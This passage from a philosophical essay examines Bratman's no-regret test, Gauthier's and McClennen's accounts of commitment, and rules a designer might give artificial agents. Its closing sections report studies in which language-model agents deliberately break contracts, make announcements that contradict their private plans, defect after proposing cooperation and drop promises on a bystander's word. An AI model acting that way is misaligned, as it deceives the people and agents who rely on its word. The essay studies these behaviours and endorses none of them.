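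Bratman solves this by supposing that she also cares, for its own sake, about governing her life over time. At the party, this concern is part of her standpoint, along with her wish for more wine. If it is strong enough, her standpoint as a whole favours stopping at one glass, and her judgement can shift back to favour stopping too. Bratman accepts that other ends will sometimes be stronger and she will drink more. He rejects a simpler concern for steadfastness because he sees little value in mere consistency over time.

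The same concern could also support drinking the toxin, since a woman who drinks on Wednesday because she decided to on Monday is following through on her plan. Bratman considers replying that avoiding the illness matters more to her than self-governance, but he sees no principled reason why wine shouldn't matter more to the other woman. So he returns to regret. He compares a person's conduct over time with several people acting together, whose intentions and plans fit together. Someone who stops at one glass acts "together" with her morning self and with the self who will look back on the party, while someone who drinks the toxin acts together with Monday's self but not with the later self who will regret it. Bratman holds that the later self matters because plans often extend, at least implicitly, to the time of looking back.

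If an agent's plan settles how far ahead she must look, Bratman can respond to the cult case, since the daughter's plan might end with the visit, before anyone reprograms her. But then the woman offered the million could plan only as far as swallowing the toxin. Bratman needs some limit on where a plan can end, and the claim that plans often include looking back later does not provide one.

Millgram doubts that many people care about self-governance in the way Bratman supposes. He thinks the popularity of romance novels and thrillers suggests that people long to be swept away by uncontrollable passions or urgent events. They also take jobs that leave them subject to an employer's whims. Millgram also argues that a battalion commander who acts on orders but plans incoherently seems to make the same mistake as someone who plans incoherently in running her own life, so the explanation should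 be the same for both. Bratman at one point limits his discussion to people who care about governing themselves, but then this argument gives someone who doesn't care no reason to defer to her later regret.

Chrisoula Andreou, a philosopher who works on choice over time, criticises Bratman's main example of temptation. She argues that on one interpretation, the example either is not clearly a case of giving in to temptation or needs no new theory. On another, it raises different problems from the ones Bratman describes, and his solution does not directly address them.

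A man might think that one glass a night is the best general pattern but that tonight is worth an exception. If he is right, it isn't obvious that he gives in to temptation by having more. If he instead still thinks at the party that such exceptions are a mistake, his present judgement already favours stopping, and he doesn't need his earlier resolution to reach that conclusion. Bratman (2021), in his replies to critics of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, answers that these general assessments are common and important but need not play a fundamental role in keeping a resolution. His account then depends mostly on the concern for self-governance, which makes Millgram's doubt about that concern more serious.

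### The neighbour's harvest

The test has its greatest practical disadvantage in Gauthier's harvest case, once the neighbour has helped the farmer and she is about to leave for Florida. Suppose each of them values receiving help with a harvest at 10 and giving it at −4. Each gets 6 if they help each other and 0 if they harvest alone. The farmer gets 10 if she takes his help and leaves without returning it.

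She now prefers to leave, so she thinks ahead to her life in Florida. If she stays and helps, she will not be glad she did, because a week of hard work will have gained her nothing. If she leaves, she will not wish she had stayed, because she will have had her harvest and kept the week for herself, and she is indifferent to the neighbour. Under the no-regret test, she should therefore leave.

But she can work this out beforehand, so by the linking principle she can't sincerely assure him that she will help. Without that assurance he doesn't help her either, and both end with 0. Under Gauthier's rule, she gets 6 by keeping her word and would have had 0 without giving it, so she can give the assurance and both end with 6.

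This verdict on the harvest follows from Bratman's test, although he does not draw it in either the 2005 paper or the 2017 essay. As in the toxin case, she already has the benefit by the time she has to act. The loss is harder to dismiss here because the neighbour also loses his 6, and because people often have to rely on someone who has already got what she wanted, whereas few will ever receive an offer like the billionaire's.

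Johanna Thoma notes in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) that a tempted person's ranking of the outcomes changes, while the farmer's never does. This helps to explain the result. Ann will later disagree with her present preference, so the no-regret test can count against acting on it. Once in Florida, the farmer will still agree with the preference held just before leaving, so there is no later disagreement for the test to draw on.

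Thoma argues that Gauthier has the opposite problem. In the harvest case, he can measure ways of deliberating against fixed preferences. But suppose someone plans to watch one episode of a television show during her coffee break and, after the first, wants a second. The way of deliberating that best serves her preferences at that moment would let her watch both, so Gauthier can't show that a habit of resisting serves them best. Thoma notes that in 1997 Gauthier came to doubt whether his account should extend to temptation.

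Bratman can reply that his test depends on what the agent cares about, and that Gauthier's farmer is unusual. Most people would feel ashamed of taking a neighbour's help and leaving. Someone who expected that shame would be glad to have stayed and regret having left, so she would pass the test and could give a sincere assurance. This is a good answer for most actual farmers, but it does not help two people who care only about their own harvests, and Gauthier built his case to find out whether rationality alone would let such people cooperate.

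The farmers can also sign a contract, which the billionaire's terms rule out. If it costs each of them 1 to draw up, they still end with 5 each. Bratman can therefore say that people who can't rely on each other's intentions should use outside incentives. But a contract helps only if someone can enforce it after one of them has moved to Florida. Without an enforceable contract, two farmers who both follow his test will harvest alone, and Bratman has to accept that loss because he denies that a benefit already received can be a reason to act.

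## Choosing a reconsideration rule for an artificial agent

A person who follows the no-regret test has to give up the million. The designer of an artificial agent may have another option, because she can decide in advance how the agent will treat its own plans. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), six years before he proposed the no-regret test, Bratman suggested that a designer might have good reason to build an agent that would drink the toxin.

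### Habits of reconsideration and Smart's objection

Most of the 1992 paper is about people who learn something new after making a plan. Suppose a man has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than he expected. He could rethink his evening, but that takes time and may upset other arrangements that depend on the plan. Ideally, he would reconsider only if doing so would change his mind and the benefit would outweigh the time and disruption.

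He usually can't work this out at the door, because that would itself take more deliberation. So people rely on what Bratman calls habits of reconsideration, which determine without deliberation whether they reconsider a plan when they learn something new. Bratman judges these habits by how well they serve a person's desires in the long run. If a habit does this well enough, it is reasonable to follow it in leaving a plan alone, and then to carry out the plan, even if reconsidering would have favoured something else. Firm habits are also valuable because of how other people respond to them. A friend will go further out of her way to keep a lunch date with someone who rarely cancels.

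The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had attacked a similar structure in ethics. Rule utilitarians choose rules by their consequences and then judge particular acts by the rules. Suppose they choose a rule of keeping promises, but breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would do the most good. Someone who accepted the rule only for its consequences seems to have no reason to follow it here, and Smart called following it anyway "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman sees that his account of habits of reconsideration is open to the same charge.

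He answers by limiting what the habits cover. A person must reconsider, whatever her habits, if it is obvious to her that changing her plan is worth the trouble and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement.

McClennen thinks Bratman's own framework leads further than this. Bratman counts the benefits of coordination, including coordination between a person's earlier and later selves, in favour of firm habits. McClennen argues that the toxin offer poses a coordination problem of this kind, since tonight's self has an interest in tomorrow's self drinking, but tomorrow's self has none. In his version of the story, the machine also checks whether the person will stick to her intention. A habit of not reopening plans like this one would win her the million, so it is a good habit by Bratman's measure. Bratman replies that McClennen needs the habit to apply even when following it would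 obviously leave her worse off. By the afternoon, drinking the toxin is obviously pointless, so she must reconsider.

Bratman concedes that habits with no exception for obvious cases might sometimes produce better results than habits with his limit, and he gives the toxin as an example. He defends the limit by arguing that a person who thinks about her reasons could not accept a habit that lacked it.

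### Bratman's conjecture about machines

This defence applies when the same person justifies the habit by its results and later meets a case where the results favour breaking it. Bratman points out that when people build a planning machine, the designer justifies the habit and the machine meets the case. The designer can compare strategies by their long-run results, install the best one and stop there. If resolute choice works best for some range of cases, she may build it in, although Bratman would not recommend it to a reflective person. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) had already outlined a planning agent whose plans limit how much further reasoning it does, so the designer has to specify when something new may override a plan.

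DeHelian and McClennen reply that resolute choice does not require separate standards for people and machines. They deny that McClennen defended following a habit regardless of its disadvantages in the particular case. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that a resolute plan must be defensible both when the agent makes it and when she acts on it, because the coordination it provides saves resources she values at both times. A reflective person could endorse such a plan while carrying it out, so Smart's objection would have less force against it. It is harder to see how drinking the toxin meets this condition, since by then drinking would save nothing the drinker values.

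*Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions* (1992), a comment printed directly after Bratman's paper, also rejects the distinction. Every real system takes time to reason and has to schedule its reasoning, so its plans gain some stability just because it is busy with other things. Reflection also cannot override every rule a reasoner uses. The comment concludes that people's ability to review their own reasoning does not set them apart from machines.

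Bratman's distinction is sound, but it separates agents that can examine their own rules from agents that can't, and some machines, like people, can now do so. A simple planner doesn't examine its override rule, but an agent built on a language model can write out both the reason for its rule and the reason for breaking it. If a designer gives such an agent a resolute rule, the agent itself may still raise Smart's objection.

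### Four rules compared

A designer who chooses a rule by its results has at least four options: sophistication, the no-regret test, Gauthier's rule and an updateless policy. An agent with an updateless policy acts as it would have chosen to act before learning which situation it is in. It still learns things, but it responds to them only in the ways that looked best in advance.

Two cases help distinguish these rules. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case, a driver finds a woman stranded in the desert. He judges intentions well and will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him when they arrive. She has no money on her, cares only about herself and will never see him again, so once in town she gains nothing by paying. Suppose the rescue is worth 100 to her and the fare costs her 10.

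In counterfactual mugging, someone who can reliably predict an agent's choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for 10. If it lands heads, he pays the agent 100, but only if he predicts that it would have handed over the 10 on tails. The agent learns that the coin landed tails. Before the toss, being willing to pay was worth 45 on average (half of 100 minus half of 10), but paying now would cost the agent 10 and gain it nothing.

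The table gives each agent's choice and what following the rule is worth to it at the outset, assuming that others predict it correctly.

| Rule | Toxin | Parfit's hitchhiker | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophistication | Would not drink: 0 | Would not pay: 0 | Refuses: 0 |
| No-regret test | Would not drink: 0 | Would not pay: 0 | Refuses: 0 |
| Gauthier's rule | Drinks: 90 | Pays: 90 | Refuses: 0 |
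| Updateless policy | Drinks: 90 | Pays: 90 | Pays: 45 |

The no-regret test does no better than sophistication here because it helps only when an agent's ranking of its options changes and later changes back, as Ann's does at dinner. It would not help an artificial agent with fixed goals. But it could help a coding agent that plans to run every test before releasing a program and then, after hours of work, ranks finishing quickly above testing. If the agent would later rank testing first again, the no-regret test gives it a reason to keep to its plan.

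Gauthier's agent pays the driver because it ends up with 90, whereas without the commitment to pay it would have been left in the desert with 0. It refuses to pay the mugger because paying would leave it with −10, whereas without a commitment it would have had 0. In the usual version, the agent hears about the mugger's offer only after the coin toss, so it has no earlier commitment to keep.

### Gauthier's example with a chance event

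Gauthier gives a farming example that shows the same gap between his rule and an updateless policy. A farmer is deciding whether to assure her neighbour that she will return his help. Exchanging help has a 0.8 chance of leaving her with 8 and a 0.2 chance of leaving her with 0, so its expected value is 6.4. Without his help she gets 5, so the assurance looks worth giving.

If she is unlucky, however, keeping her word gives her 0, and she would have had 5 if she had never given it, so under Gauthier's simple rule she drops the commitment. The neighbour can foresee this. He gets 10 if she returns his help, 0 if she doesn't, and 9 if he never helps. An assurance that holds only when she is lucky is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him, which is less than 9, so he declines and she gets 5. An updateless farmer would return the help either way, so he would help and she would average 6.4.

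Gauthier's earlier view, that an agent should carry out any commitment it was rational to make, would also yield the 6.4. His revised rule recovers some of the loss through policies. Compared with going without help, the farmer gains 3 from each lucky exchange and loses 5 from each unlucky one, so four lucky exchanges and one unlucky one leave her 7 ahead. She can therefore keep her word in the unlucky case as part of a policy. Gauthier counts both past and expected benefits of the policy, so by the same reasoning an agent that expected many coin tosses could pay the mugger.

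Gauthier's rule still excludes following through on a single unlucky exchange or an apocalyptic threat. An updateless agent would carry out such a threat if making it had looked worthwhile in advance. Many designers would count that against the updateless policy, even though it has the highest payoff in the table.

### Reopened rules, early mistakes and misread intentions

Suppose a designer gives an agent Gauthier's rule but lets the agent reconsider the rule itself. If the agent has promised to pay a driver for a ride out of the desert, it may decide once in town that paying gains it nothing, and keep the fare. A driver who can predict this will leave the agent in the desert, so the agent gains nothing from having the rule. If the designer instead prevents the agent from ever reconsidering a plan, the agent may drink the toxin even after learning that the glass contains something lethal.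 The rule therefore needs exceptions for surprises, and the agent has to judge what counts as a surprise.

The designer must also decide who may release the agent from a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whose releases language models accept in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person owed the act had released them from it. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. Such an agent is easy to correct, but nobody can rely on its promises because a bystander can cancel them.

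Updateless policies also depend heavily on the beliefs an agent starts with. Suppose two bargaining agents can each insist on a large share or yield, and both lose badly if both insist. An agent that expects most others to yield may do best, by its own estimate, to commit to insisting whatever it later learns about its opponent. If the opponent started with the same belief, they both insist. An agent that waits to see what its opponent does avoids this, but an opponent who knows that it will yield can exploit it. The agent has to choose between these risks at the start, when it knows least. Gauthier's rule limits the damage, because an agent can drop a commitment if it finds that it would have been better off making none. In the farming example, that protection lowers the average payoff by 1.4.

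The table also assumes that other people read the agent correctly. Suppose the driver is right about a hitchhiker's intentions with probability *p*, whether or not she would pay. A hitchhiker who would pay gets a lift with probability *p* and averages 90*p*, while one who would not pay gets a lift only when the driver is wrong and averages 100(1 − *p*). With a fare of 10, being willing to pay is better when *p* is above about 0.53, which is only slightly better than chance. With a fare of 80, *p* would have to be above about 0.83.

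### Binding the agent from outside

A designer can avoid some of these problems by making the agent unable to break its commitment. A program can store a decision and return it when the time comes, or a separate filter can block every action except the agreed one. Like Gauthier's couch, this leaves the agent with no later decision to make.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) model a robot that commits itself by removing actions from the set it can later choose from. They assume that people expect the robot to take the worst action still open to it. Ruling out actions can therefore only improve what people think they can achieve, which gives the robot a reason to commit itself, since its goal is to increase human power. But the robot never has to decide whether to keep a commitment, because it cannot break one in the model.

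Kavka's billionaire would reject such a device. Most people who deal with an artificial agent would accept one, because they want the payment or the work and don't care whether an intention produced it. An escrow account, where a third party holds the fare until the hitchhiker reaches town, would satisfy the driver, but someone has to run the account and both sides have to trust it. An intention alone makes the account unnecessary, provided that the other side can recognise the intention and the agent will act on it.

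### Experiments with language-model agents

Several studies from 2026 tested whether language-model agents do what they said or agreed they would do. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) is the closest to Gauthier's harvest example. Its agents carried out supply contracts in a simulated catering business over eleven weeks, alternating between payment and production weeks. The last week was a payment week, so a customer could still owe money after receiving the final delivery. The two sides could not communicate once the contract began, and the game ended with that payment, so the customer lost nothing by withholding it.

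Sajja and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on 180 supplied contracts. In one set of games, the other party was a program that kept to the contract as long as the model did. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of these games, typically by withholding the final payment. It ended with an average of 366, compared with 344 for a programmed customer that complied. As suppliers, the three models broke the contract first in 16% to 42% of games. Easier contracts did not make the models more reliable. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, 93.6% of the customers' breaches were classed as deliberate.

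The prompts told the agents to maximise their own utility, so it is unsurprising that they reasoned much as the standard view recommends. When the experimenters told the agents either not to break the contract first or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate of breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, and the agents generally earned less. The prospect of future dealings is an outside incentive, which Gauthier removed by sending his farmer to Florida. The instruction is closer to a rule that a designer installs, and its result suggests that even a sentence in a prompt can have much of the effect of such a rule. But the programmed partners did not try to judge the agents' intentions before dealing with them, so the experiment could not show whether reliable agents get better offers.

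Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in one-round games and found that the models departed from a public announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. But the experimenters had assigned the announcements, so the models had never decided to do what was announced.

In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let three models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds, and in each round every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick in another. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of them already contradicted the agent's private plan. These plans show that the agents never intended to do what they announced, so they were not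 abandoning an intention. GPT-5.2 was an exception in a game where someone has to volunteer to take a loss, since it had planned only 4.5% of the announcements it broke. But it had heard the other agents' announcements before it acted, so it may have been responding to new information.

When the experimenters mixed models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk, and the resulting differences in payoff lasted all ten rounds. An agent that keeps its word can therefore lose out if its partners treat its announcements as empty talk.

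*From Apology to Action* (2026) describes a trial in which Claude proposed that both agents cooperate, then defected while the other cooperated. A single trial can't show whether Claude meant the proposal when it made it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines a different failure, in which agents promise things they have no means of doing.

None of these experiments tests the toxin structure. To test it, experimenters would have to reward an agent for intending to do something that would leave it worse off, give the reward before the time for acting, and then leave the agent free to refuse without penalty. They would also need a way to detect the intention. They could read the model's private plan, but Shi and colleagues warn that what a model writes there may not reflect the process that produces its choice.
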